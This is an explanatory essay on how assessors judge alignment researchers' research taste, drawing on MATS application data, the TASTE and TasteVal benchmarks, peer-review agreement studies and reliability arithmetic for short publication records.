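# How funders and hiring managers assess alignment researchers' taste

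## What research taste is, and who has to judge it

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and keep doing it as they become more capable. Most people can work in the field only if a company or nonprofit hires them, a funder gives them a grant, or a fellowship supplies a mentor and a stipend. Anyone who makes or advises on these decisions is an assessor. Assessors look for both technical ability and research taste. Research taste is skill at choosing problems and experiments worth doing and at drawing the right conclusions from the results, which is separate from skill at carrying out the experiments.

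People in the field use the word more loosely than that. The Alignment Forum's *Research Taste*, a glossary entry on one of the field's main discussion sites, describes an intuition that "guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry". MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and described taste more practically, as the ability to spot promising directions, scope projects sensibly and set priorities without constant guidance. Neither description mentions interpreting results, but the definition should include it, because asking a good question is no use if the researcher misreads the answer.

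Take two researchers who write equally good code and know the same statistics. Both work on probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input and estimate whether the model is lying. The first spends a year raising a probe's accuracy from 95% to 98% on prompts that instruct the model to lie. The work is careful and the number is correct, but nobody would act differently at 98% than at 95%, since the open question is whether the probe also catches lies that no prompt asked for. The second researcher spends three weeks on a crude test of exactly that. If the probe fails, the extra three points were never worth a year; if it works, there is now a reason to spend the year. (The example is invented, and tidier than real cases. An assessor who visited both after six months might find a handsome draft paper on one desk and a messy notebook on the other.)

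### What assessors can mistake for taste

Execution is the skill most easily confused with taste. Junior researchers usually work on problems their supervisors chose, so a well-run project shows that they can run a project but not whether they can choose good problems. The people MATS interviewed complained that three-month fellowship projects are often too short to show which researchers are independent and which do well only under close supervision.

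Intelligence helps with taste, particularly with interpreting results, but very able people also pick problems because they are hard or elegant. MATS tests the two separately. Applicants for its Winter 2027 cohort took a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning, and MATS told empirical-track applicants who advanced to expect standardised assessments of research taste and technical skill.

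Knowledge of the field is harder to separate from taste. Someone who doesn't know that a question already has an answer will choose it and look foolish, but a month of reading would fix that. It is harder to notice when a candidate who has read everything lacks taste, because they can propose the same project as everyone else, and its popularity will make it sound sensible.

An assessor's verdict can also depend on whether they agree with the candidate's research agenda. For example, an assessor might think that interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, will not help with the systems that matter. They will then count a candidate's choice of an interpretability problem as a mistake. They may be right, but their verdict depends partly on their own forecast about the field, and experienced researchers disagree about such forecasts. One partial remedy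 is to ask whether the choice makes sense given the candidate's own premises, and to judge those premises separately.

### Why taste is hard to see in alignment

Much alignment research concerns systems that nobody has built yet. To test a method for supervising an AI more capable than its supervisors, researchers have to use a stand-in, such as a weaker model supervising a stronger one. Whether the stand-in was a good choice depends on what the later systems turn out to be like, so it may take years after the hiring decision to find out whether a researcher picked a good problem.

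Feedback can also fail to arrive. If a safeguard is in place and no disaster follows, the safeguard may have worked, or there may have been no disaster to prevent. Citations accumulate, but they reflect what other researchers found useful or fashionable, and those researchers face the same uncertainty. Early-stage work is also hard to judge by its results. EA Funds, which runs several grantmaking funds, expects most grants from its new AI fund to return little or nothing and an occasional large success to make up for the rest. If that is right, one failed project is very little evidence about the taste of the person who chose it. An assessor would need to see many choices by the same person to find a meaningful pattern, and beginners haven't made that many.

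Most results are also the work of several people. On a paper with eight authors, one person may have picked the question, another noticed that the first result was an artefact, and a third written nearly all the code. The author list doesn't reliably show who did what.

### Why employers say they want it

The MATS interviews brought up two reasons why employers value research taste. The first is that organisations have too few senior people to supervise newcomers, and each can mentor only so many before the quality drops. Employers therefore prefer people who need little supervision, which in research means people who can be trusted to decide what to do next. The second is automation, because interviewees expected that within two to five years AI systems would reduce demand for junior staff who carry out technical work, and that judgement about what to build and whether an AI's output is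 any good would become more valuable.

For present hiring, however, the same interviews found a strong preference for what MATS calls Iterators, researchers who run experiments quickly within an established agenda. A majority of the technical organisations expected to value Connectors, who create new research paradigms, more within two years. When a reader asked how the forecasts in MATS's 2024 report had held up, MATS replied that it had not expressly checked, though its categories still seemed sound. MATS describes the work as a synthesis of interview impressions rather than a quantitative study, and it has some interest in the answer because it supplies researchers. The interviews are decent evidence that assessors say they want taste, but they can't show how much weight assessors give it when choosing between two actual candidates.

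### Who assesses, and what each decides

Laboratories and nonprofits decide whom to employ. According to MATS, the largest AI companies separate research posts from implementation posts, which involve turning safety ideas into parts of a commercial product and go largely to the companies' own engineers. Taste in the sense used here matters most for the research posts. Employers have an advantage over every other assessor because they keep watching the person after the decision and can redirect a badly chosen project. They rely heavily on references from people they trust.

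Funders mostly lack that advantage. A grant to an independent researcher may cover six months or a year of choices that no manager reviews, so the funder has to judge the person's taste in advance, along with the proposal. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is one of the funders that MATS recommends to people who want to pursue independent research or build their skills.

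The Long-Term Future Fund used to be another. It had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017, often as the first funder of a person or project, when its managers announced in August 2026 that they were closing it. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives reasons that bear on who should judge taste. The fund had relied mainly on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work they were funding and a minority of it on grants. The announcement argues that full-time grantmaking is a poor way to develop deep views, because grantmakers have little contact with the technical work. It also acknowledges that dedicated staff are good at processing many small applications.

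The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, takes the opposite approach. EA Funds has given it a full-time team, and typical grants will be below $150,000. Neither side offers evidence that its kind of assessor picks better researchers. But the old fund's managers declined to hand over its name, saying that its record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people and that a new team would have to earn its own.

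Those managers will direct up to three-quarters of the remaining money, about $2.8 million, mainly through Lightcone Commons. This new platform pays evaluators with strong track records to recommend grants to donors, and it planned to move about $20 million in its first round.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises evaluators, whom it calls Recommenders, to advise the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. For 2026 it assigned six Recommenders and $10–20 million to its main track, and three Recommenders and $2–4 million to each of two smaller tracks. Individual researchers can apply only through a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives the money on their behalf. The Recommenders change between rounds, and the fund tells applicants that different people, who may hold different opinions, will probably evaluate a second application.

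Fellowships decide who gets to start in alignment research. MATS, the best documented, has mentors rank the applicants they would like to work with. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has also run a fellowship, and some MATS applicants in 2026 took a take-home test designed by Anthropic. These decisions affect more than a few months of mentoring, because fellows leave with a project and a referee, which employers and funders will ask for next. MATS says that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Applicants whom a fellowship wrongly rejects have less to show the next assessor, and nobody learns what they would have done as fellows.

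### The MATS application data

There is little public data on how assessors in alignment choose people. The largest source is MATS (2026), a set of 31 analyses dated 10 May 2026. It covers five cohorts of applicants, with the most detail on the summer 2026 cohort.

That cohort's selection had three stages. Applicants first submitted their background and motivation, and a language model screened out those who clearly fell short. A language model then scored the remaining applications against written rubrics, and the resulting composite score largely decided who went on. In the third stage applicants applied to particular streams, a stream being one or more mentors with a shared research agenda, and each stream reviewed its own applicants. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the counts:

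| Stage | Applicants | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by streams | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The other 63 ranked applicants went on a waiting list. "Ranked" means that at least one stream put the applicant on its preference list. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* uses ranking as its main outcome because the number of offers depends on how many places the cohort has. Ranking happens before the fellowship's research begins, so a signal that predicts it has only been shown to predict which applicants mentors want.

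The analyses measure how applicants did afterwards using mentor evaluations, the ratings that mentors give fellows during the programme, which exist only for earlier cohorts. According to MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, mentors rate domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment. They do not rate taste, though an assessor can mistake at least three of these four qualities for it. Mentors also do not separate the four very well. MATS reports that a single factor of overall quality accounts for 60–70% of the variation in the ratings.

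Attributing these analyses to MATS is an inference from their content. They list no author or publisher, they are on a general hosting service rather than MATS's own site, and MATS does not appear to have acknowledged them. They look like internal working papers for whoever designs the next selection round. MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* cites an instruction file of the kind that Anthropic's coding agent uses, so an AI agent probably did part of the work.

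It is a fairly safe one, because MATS's site describes the same three stages and the same ranking by mentors, and the 5.7% offer rate is within the 4–7% that MATS publishes as usual. *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, an account by someone accepted for the following cohort, independently describes a research-taste test built on a fictional AI scenario, which fits what the analyses report.

The details are less reliable. Several of the analyses put the number of applicants who reached the third stage at about 600, but the table lists 804. The number on the empirical track at that stage is 638 in one place and 791 in another. The overview describes the summer programme as having just started, although MATS's *Summer 2026* puts its beginning in June. Large differences in these data are probably real, but small ones are not very reliable.

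### Reliability, validity, AUC and range restriction

Reliability is how closely two independent assessments of the same person or proposal agree. If two grantmakers independently score the same thirty proposals, which of them an applicant gets hardly matters if their scores correlate at 0.9, but matters a great deal if they correlate at 0.1. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes applying to nine streams and being rejected by eight before OpenAI's safety team said yes. An applicant would see mixed results like these if reliability were low, but they aren't a clean measurement of it, since streams want different things and have few places.

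Predictive validity is how strongly a rating made now correlates with performance measured later. If a funder scores applicants today and the scores correlate at 0.3 with the quality of the applicants' research in five years, the scores account for 9% of the variation in that quality (0.3 squared). When the errors in a rating are random, its correlation with any later outcome cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, which can be estimated from the correlation between two assessors' ratings. If that correlation is only 0.25, neither assessor's ratings can correlate with any later outcome above 0.5.

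AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly drawn successful candidate scored higher than a randomly drawn unsuccessful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. If two successful candidates scored 8 and 5 and two unsuccessful ones scored 6 and 3, the successful candidate scored higher in three of the four possible pairs (all but 5 against 6), so the AUC is 0.75.

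A test's AUC depends on what counts as success, so a test can look good when judged by one outcome and still fail to predict another. In three MATS cohorts, scores on a commercial coding test predicted admission with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.78, but MATS found that the same scores had about zero correlation with mentor evaluations.

Range restriction complicates that comparison, because a correlation weakens when only those who passed the selection can be followed up. Height matters in basketball, but among professional players it may be a poor predictor of who scores most, because the short candidates weren't selected. Mentors rate only the fellows whom MATS admitted, who had unusually high coding scores, so a correlation near zero among them doesn't prove that coding skill is useless. The test might separate inadequate candidates from adequate ones but not distinguish among the adequate.

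The composite score's measured accuracy depends on which applicants are included. MATS reports that the score predicted which applicants mentors would rank, with an AUC of 0.82 among all 1,683 applicants to the empirical track and 0.68 among the 791 who reached the streams. The higher figure is partly circular, because the score itself decided who reached the streams and mentors could rank only those applicants. The lower figure avoids this problem but leaves out most of the weak applicants, whom the score might have easily distinguished from the strong ones. It is therefore the fairer measure of how well the score predicts mentors' own choices, though it is probably too low.

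## How far experienced researchers agree about good research

Alignment research can take years to prove right or wrong, so assessors mostly have to check their choices against other people's opinions. Asking experienced researchers is a good way to measure a candidate's taste only if those researchers mostly agree about which work is good.

The most direct evidence from alignment comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a project in Anthropic's fellowship to test whether AI models can judge safety research proposals. The researchers needed human verdicts to score the models against, so they first had to find out whether the humans agreed with each other.

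### The TASTE experiment

Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's models, wrote the proposals. The team gave it 93 real proposals that researchers at Anthropic, the nonprofit Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had pitched to Anthropic's fellows. For each, the model worked out a question that could have led to it. One question was what research would help when defences against prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text that a model reads) score well on benchmarks but then fail against new attacks. The team added its own questions and cut the list to 45. The model drafted 80 proposals for each question, and mostly automatic filters kept three per question, leaving 135 proposals of roughly 280 words each.

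Ten researchers from MATS and Constellation, an AI safety research centre, judged the proposals. They had between six months and four years of experience, so some were fairly new to research. Four of the ten read the three proposals for each question. Working alone, they scored each proposal from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time alignment researcher) and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements, and both members revised their scores. The two pairs didn't discuss the proposals with each other, so the team could check a researcher's revised opinion against the opinions of two people who hadn't influenced it.

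Baig and colleagues took two proposals at a time and counted how often researchers from different pairs preferred the same one. Choosing at random would give 50% agreement.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion | Comparisons (before / after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% | 123 / 114 |
| Medium | 49% | 42% | 171 / 174 |
| Strong | 59% | 68% | 76 / 65 |
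| Any | 53% | 49% | 370 / 353 |

Before discussion, the researchers' agreement was barely above chance, and discussion didn't raise it overall. The falls in the weak and medium rows are probably noise. Agreement rose only among confident researchers, from 59% to 68%. Averaging a confident researcher's first score with their partner's gave 57%, so discussion seems to have added something beyond averaging. But the 68% comes from 65 comparisons, less than a fifth of the total, and its margin of error is at least 11 percentage points.

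### Why the published figure is 77%

Baig and colleagues estimate that researchers agree with the finished benchmark's verdicts 77% of the time. This is higher than the earlier 68% because the team kept only the easier comparisons.

A pair of proposals was included only if one researcher, after discussion, was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart on the five-point scale. For proposals written for different questions, the researchers' scores after discussion gave about 8,500 usable comparisons, of which 135 (under 2%) met both conditions. Altogether 166 pairs passed, but a few proposals appeared repeatedly, one of them in 40 pairs. The team therefore limited each proposal to at most ten pairs, which left 92 pairs.

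The filter is fair because it uses only the first researcher's confidence and scores, not whether anyone else agreed. Even two film critics who often disagree would agree on most pairs where the first is sure that one film is far better. So the 77% is useful evidence that when a researcher feels sure about a large difference after talking it through, colleagues would usually see it too, which is a good reason to ask assessors how confident they are. But assessors rarely need help with those cases. Their hard decisions are between candidates just above and just below the cut-off, and the filter removed the pairs that were similarly close.

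The figure is also less certain than it looks. For many pairs, no researcher outside the original discussion had scored both proposals, so the team took one score for each proposal from the other discussion pair, sometimes from two different people. Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement on the 50 pairs that another researcher had scored in full. When they chose at random which surplus pairs to drop, the estimate ranged from 70% to 82%, and without the four most common proposals it was about 70%. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 verdicts and another supplied 27, so to a fair extent TASTE measures agreement with these two people.

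### Why the researchers disagreed

The team recorded the discussions and had a language model, Claude Fable 5, summarise 129 disagreements and sort them by main cause. Some were plain mistakes. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work, and in 6% the text had confused both. More time and better writing would fix most of these.

The two largest groups of disagreements are harder to resolve. In 23% of cases the researchers made different predictions, for example about whether a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave. In another 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. One pair disagreed about a proposal to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) leave detectable traces. One researcher liked it as a simple first step that somebody ought to take.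 The other thought it only did what the question asked, and preferred a more original proposal. After talking, they understood each other's views, but both kept their rankings.

A model sorted the cases, and nearly a fifth of them fitted none of its categories, so the exact percentages don't deserve much weight. If they are roughly right, over 40% of the disagreement came from forecasts and priorities that competent people can disagree about.

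### The models' scores, and two objections

Fable 5 did best of the 19 models tested, matching the benchmark's verdicts 60% of the time. The others scored between 41% and 59%. With so few pairs, each score could be wrong by about ten points in either direction, so most of these models may have been guessing. That should concern anyone who uses language models to screen applicants. The models erred partly because they gave too much credit to proposals that answered the question neatly, although the instructions told them not to. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%.

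When the team announced the results, one reader objected that it was misleading to conclude that models do worse than human researchers. The reader pointed out that the researchers had discussed their verdicts and the models hadn't, and that human agreement beat chance only after discussion. A team member accepted both points and agreed that a fairer conclusion would compare models with pairs of researchers after a discussion. But the team member defended testing the models alone, arguing that a capable model should make better use of extra reasoning time than of a scripted imitation of a conversation. Fable 5 improved with more reasoning, from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest, but most of the other models didn't.

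Another reader doubted that anyone could form a considered opinion of a proposal in the ten minutes or so that each researcher gave it. Researchers spent 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion on every 15 proposals. Baig and colleagues also ran an extra exercise, without discussion, that compared human-written proposals with model-written ones. Each kind won about half the time, but the reviewers also agreed with each other only about half the time, so the result could not show whether the two kinds were equally good. The team concluded that the reviewers had needed more time and a discussion.

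Researchers might well agree more if they read for longer. But an assessor would need more than 33 hours to give ten minutes to each of 200 applications, so the conditions in TASTE aren't obviously worse than those for real decisions.

### Agreement in ordinary peer review

Researchers in other fields also disagree about which work is good. The organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, have twice sent a sample of submissions to two independent committees. In 2014 the committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. When the organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 23% (Beygelzimer et al., 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*).

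Those rates of disagreement are low partly because committees reject most papers. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers by lottery would disagree on only 37.5% of them (2 × 0.25 × 0.75). In both years, the other committee would have rejected about half of the papers that one committee accepted. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who had chaired the 2014 conference, reanalysed its scores in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* and attributed half of the variation to the subjective opinions of individual reviewers, which corresponds to a reliability of about 0.5 for a single reviewer.

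Agreement can be lower in grant review. Pier and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the US National Institutes of Health's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. On average, two reviewers' scores for the same application were no closer together than scores for two different applications. The reviewers also differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score, much as the TASTE researchers differed over how to weigh novelty against tractability.

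Both studies covered a limited range of quality, a problem known as range restriction. The NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, so the study contained no hopeless ones. TASTE has a milder version of the problem, because its proposals had already survived several rounds of filtering, and 776 of the researchers' 1,071 scores were a 2 or a 3. The studies suggest that experts can't reliably rank work that is already decent, but they give little reason to doubt that experts can tell decent work from bad. An assessor's early rejections are therefore probably more reliable than the final choice among people on a shortlist.

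### What disagreement does to a correlation

Disagreement between assessors also makes it harder to find out whether their judgements predict anything. The standard correction, which the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904, is known as the attenuation formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the rating × reliability of the outcome measure)

The true correlation is the one that would appear if nobody made random errors. Each actual rating is a true value plus some random error. The errors add variation that is unrelated to the outcome, so the correlation shrinks. Random errors in measuring the outcome shrink it too.

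Suppose that research taste correlates at 0.6 with the quality of a person's later research. A funder has one assessor rate each applicant, with a reliability of 0.4. Five years later, a panel judges the research of everyone who applied, with a reliability of 0.5. The funder will observe a correlation of only about 0.27, which is 0.6 multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Squaring the correlations gives the share of variation in research quality that each accounts for. Taste accounts for 36%, but the funder's ratings appear to account for only 7%, so the funder might reasonably but wrongly conclude that taste hardly matters.

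If the funder raised the reliability of its ratings to 0.8, for example by averaging several assessors' ratings, the observed correlation would rise to 0.38. Even perfect ratings would not raise it above 0.42, because the panel's verdicts would still be noisy. This limit matters a good deal in alignment, where the outcome measure is usually another set of opinions.

The TASTE results can be used to guess how reliable a quick reading is. If scores follow a bell curve, two researchers who pick the same proposal 53% of the time have scores that correlate at about 0.1. Ratings with a reliability of 0.1 can't correlate more strongly than about 0.3 with any later outcome, however well that outcome is measured. The guess is very rough because the researchers scored in whole numbers, the margin of error on the 53% would allow a correlation anywhere from zero to about 0.25, and the proposals were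 more alike than the applications in a real pool. Still, it suggests that one unaided reading of a short proposal is a poor basis for deciding between two plausible candidates.

The formula assumes that the errors are random and unrelated. If the assessor and the later panel both overrate work on a fashionable agenda, their ratings will correlate for that reason alone, and the funder will overestimate how well the assessor predicts good research. High agreement doesn't rule this out, since assessors who share a mistaken view will also agree.

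### Scoring taste by results

It would be better to look at what a researcher's choices achieved. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) does this for AI models, comparing them with human experts. It measures skill at designing experiments and interpreting the results, but not at choosing problems.

Each of their eight tasks is a machine-learning problem with a numerical score. They keep these tasks secret, but they describe one that they didn't use. In it, the test-taker chooses 500 million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one) from a pool ten times larger, so that a small model trained on them predicts unseen text in nine languages as well as possible. Test-takers write no code for the experiments. They describe an experiment in words, a coding agent runs it and reports the result, and they decide what to try next. The attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one high-end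 chip, or after 120 hours of elapsed time. Everyone uses the same coding agent, so a better score should reflect a better choice of experiments and a better reading of the results.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best expert attempt as the baseline. They measure taste by how much compute it saves. If the best expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach a certain score and a model reaches it in 10, the model has twice the expert's taste on that task. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3 times the expert baseline, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

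Claude Opus 5 agreed with the TASTE verdicts 51% of the time, about as often as guessing would, but it scored 1.12 on a subset of four TasteVal tasks, roughly level with the best experts (the interval runs from 0.64 to 1.85). The benchmarks may test different skills, because TASTE covers which project deserves attention and TasteVal covers how to make progress on a project that somebody else has chosen. It is also possible, though less likely, that the researchers' preferences are partly arbitrary.

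TasteVal works because its tasks can be scored quickly, usually in less than ten minutes, and with little noise. A wrong idea therefore wastes hours rather than years, and no expert has to judge whether the idea was good. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that real research is seldom so tidy. They tried a harder version of four tasks, in which the models weren't told how the scoring worked. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of an older model, Opus 4.5, fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The experts had not attempted the harder version.

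Even that version had a correct score, although it was hidden. Much of alignment has none. Of the two researchers who worked on probes for detecting lies, one spent a year raising accuracy from 95% to 98% on a fixed set of lies, and the other doubted that the set contained the right kind of lie. A task in the style of TasteVal would ask for the highest accuracy on that set, so it would reward the first researcher and give the second no credit for the doubt, even though the doubt showed better judgement.

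Cost is another obstacle to using such a test on job candidates. An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, including salary at $119 an hour. At that rate, the total would pay for nearly two weeks of work. Assessors might find a cheaper method in the transcripts. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied when they repeated the same run, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely reran an experiment. An assessor can look for the experts' habit in a candidate's work without waiting to see how the research turns out.

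*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gives the person or model being tested more freedom over the question. Six AI models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed 415 small follow-up experiments. They ranked their own proposals, and separate agents then attempted every experiment, including the lowest-ranked ones. This is an advantage over studying funding decisions, because funders almost never learn what would have happened to the work they turned down. The models' top-ranked experiment was the most valuable one more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke could not show that the rankings did better than running whichever experiment the model had written down first.

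rTaste still relies on opinion in its last step, where three AI models decided which results were valuable. But they were judging completed experiments, which can change the verdict. Kanke cites earlier work in which experts rated model-written ideas as more novel than human ones, but the models' advantage disappeared once researchers had carried out the ideas. Counting successes isn't a safe substitute for judgement. For one paper, four of the proposed experiments tested the same claim, and reviewers read all four results as supporting it. Three of the experiments required a difference of 5 percentage points for success and passed, while the fourth required 8 and failed.

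Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, instead judge proposals by what researchers went on to do. They gave AI models the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, asked for proposals, and compared these with the papers that appeared in 2026. The models reached about 26% of the human level in their choice of sources and 18% in their ideas. This standard could reward conformity, because someone who correctly saw that a whole field was on the wrong track would score badly. Zhong and colleagues checked by having experts review proposals without knowing where they came from, and the proposals that resembled no human paper got the worst ratings. That is some reassurance, although experts who shared the field's blind spots would have given the same ratings. The standard would have a further problem in alignment, where a few funders and employers have a large say in which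 projects go ahead. A candidate whose ideas matched the published record would partly be matching what earlier assessors had chosen to fund.

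## Inferring judgement from past work

Most assessors have no benchmark to give a candidate, so they infer taste from the candidate's track record, which may be two papers, some forum posts and a code repository. If a paper was good, they reason that its author probably has good taste. But a paper can succeed for reasons other than its author's choice of question and careful reading of the results. The author may have run the experiments well, the supervisor may have picked the question, or a co-author may have fixed the analysis. The lab may also have had more computing power than its rivals, or the topic may have become fashionable soon after the work began.

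### Who chose the question

Published papers rarely show who chose the question, but who wrote each section offers some clues. In *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams*, Yang, Pei and Wu (2025) inferred this from macros, the shorthand commands that scientists define in the typesetting system LaTeX. If a macro in a joint paper had appeared in one author's earlier work, they credited that author with the passage. Across 411,808 papers, first authors concentrated on technical sections such as methods and results, while last authors concentrated on the introduction and discussion. In computer science, the first author typically leads the work and the last is the senior adviser. In a junior candidate's paper, someone else may therefore have written the explanation of why the question matters.

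Writing an introduction isn't the same as having the idea, and first authors still wrote the most overall. The method is also rough. When it identified someone as a writer, authors' own statements matched 88% of the time, but it missed 31% of the people who said they had written. It probably undercounts juniors because they have used few macros before. This is enough to justify asking a candidate which author framed the paper, and it may well have been the candidate.

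Assessors can also give a researcher too little credit. *Large Teams Overshadow Individual Recognition* (2025) found that the gap between scientists' estimated contributions and the credit they received widened in teams, most of all for newcomers working with established colleagues. A student who chose the research question may get no credit for it because assessors assume the famous last author chose it.

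Co-authors affect citation counts as well. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Untangling the network effects of productivity and prominence among scientists*, assumed that a paper's chance of becoming highly cited is the sum of two numbers, one for its first author and one for its last. They estimated these numbers from the collaborations of 198,202 mid-career researchers. Among those with at least ten papers, total citations correlated at 0.36 with the researcher's own number and at 0.49 with how many prominent co-authors the researcher had. The second correlation somewhat overstates the co-authors' effect, because people who publish more collect both more citations and more collaborators. Even so, an assessor who ranks candidates by citations is partly ranking their colleagues. Referees who know who did what can help separate a candidate's contribution from those of their co-authors.

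### The arithmetic of short records

Luck is easier to deal with, because it averages out. Let r be the reliability of one paper as a measure of its author, meaning the share of the variation in papers' quality that comes from lasting differences between researchers. The rest, 1 − r, is luck that differs from paper to paper. Averaging n papers leaves the lasting part alone and divides the luck by n, so the reliability of the average is r / (r + (1 − r)/n). Multiplying top and bottom by n gives the usual form, known as the Spearman–Brown formula:

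reliability of n papers = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The same number shows how far to believe the record. The best estimate of a researcher's lasting quality is the average for comparable researchers plus the reliability times the distance between the record and that average. A record that looks outstanding should therefore shrink towards the average, and a short one should shrink a lot. If r is 0.2 and a candidate's papers average 1.5 units above the norm, the estimates are:

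| Papers | Reliability of the average | Estimated quality above the norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 1.25 |

By this arithmetic, someone with eight papers averaging 0.6 above the norm (an estimate of 0.4) is a slightly better bet than someone with a single paper at 1.5 (an estimate of 0.3), although most assessors would remember the single brilliant paper.

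An assessor might still be right to prefer the candidate with one brilliant paper. That candidate's estimate is low because the assessor knows little about them, which leaves more room for them to turn out exceptional. If the units are standard deviations of single-paper quality and everything follows a bell curve, the chance that a candidate's true quality exceeds 1.0 is about 4% for the one with the brilliant paper and about 1% for the one with eight decent papers. An employer who needs a dependable colleague should lean towards the candidate with eight papers, while a funder that expects a few large successes to make up for its other grants should probably lean towards the candidate with one.

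The formula assumes that the assessor sees all the papers, or a random selection of them. Applications often ask for the candidate's best work instead. An average researcher who has written eight papers will have a best paper about 1.3 units above the norm just by luck, so an assessor who reads only that paper needs to know how many others there were.

It also assumes that luck affects each paper independently, which may not hold when papers share a supervisor. Suppose that a fifth of the variation in quality comes from the researcher, another fifth from the lab, and the rest from luck. Eight papers from one lab then have a reliability of 0.42 as a measure of the researcher (0.2 divided by 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.6/8), and more papers from that lab could never raise it above 0.5. An assessor who saw only that the papers were consistently good might take r to be 0.4 and estimate the candidate's quality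 at about 1.3 instead of about 0.6. Two papers written under different supervisors can therefore be more informative than several written under one.

### Luck and a stable factor in physics

Nobody has measured r for taste in alignment. The best-known estimate of something similar comes from physics. *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years, and counted the citations each paper received within ten years of publication. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Physicists tended to produce their most-cited paper in early or mid-career only because they published more papers then.

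The timing was random, but some physicists' papers did consistently better than others'. Sinatra and colleagues modelled a paper's citations as Q × p, where Q is fixed for each scientist and p is drawn at random from the same distribution for everyone. On a logarithmic scale, Q had a variance of 0.21 and p had a variance of 0.93. One paper's reliability as a measure of Q is therefore 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.93), or about 0.18, which is close to the 0.2 in the table above. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about 18 papers, more than most fellowship applicants have written.

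Q was fairly stable. For 95% of the 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, the Q from the first half of their papers differed from the Q from the second half by no more than chance would explain. Sinatra and colleagues also calculated Q from each scientist's first 20 papers and used it to forecast the scientist's h-index at 40 papers (the largest h such that h of those papers have at least h citations each). The true value fell within two standard deviations of the forecast for only 71% of scientists, when accurate margins of error would have covered about 95%. They put the error in Q below 10% after 20 papers, but a simple calculation from their variances gives a figure closer to 20%. The difference may come from how they define the error.

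The model can't show that Q is taste. It assumes that scientists pick projects at random and then improve them by a factor of Q, so it treats the choice of project as luck. If some physicists reliably chose better projects, their Q would reflect this as well as their technical skill, laboratory and reputation. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know where Q comes from, and that the mathematics would be the same if Q reflected something other than ability.

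Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, pressed this last point by simulating 1,000 equally talented scientists who each published 25 papers. They copied references from one another and were more likely to copy a reference if its author already had many citations, so early luck compounded. In over half of the simulations, at least one scientist wrote three or more of the 25 most-cited papers. If citations had been independent of the author, that would have happened about 0.2% of the time. Simkin also found that Sinatra and colleagues had misdrawn one of the curves for their no-talent model, which made the model look worse than it was.

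The simulation can't test whether a scientist's advantage would last for decades, because all 25 papers appear at the start. A reputation effect should also raise the citations of papers that follow a great success, but Sinatra and colleagues saw no such rise. Simkin's result still shows that a consistently well-cited record doesn't prove consistent ability.

Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, found the same random timing in other creative fields, but the overlap in authors means this isn't a fully independent check. They point out that one great hit isn't enough for a high Q and may just be luck. Range restriction is a more serious problem for anyone assessing beginners. Everyone in the main sample had lasted 20 years, so 0.18 may understate how informative one paper is in a pool that still includes people who will leave early.

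### Parts of a record that depend on taste

Looking at more papers reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't show whether the candidate chose the research questions. To find out, an assessor has to look for decisions that only the candidate could have made.

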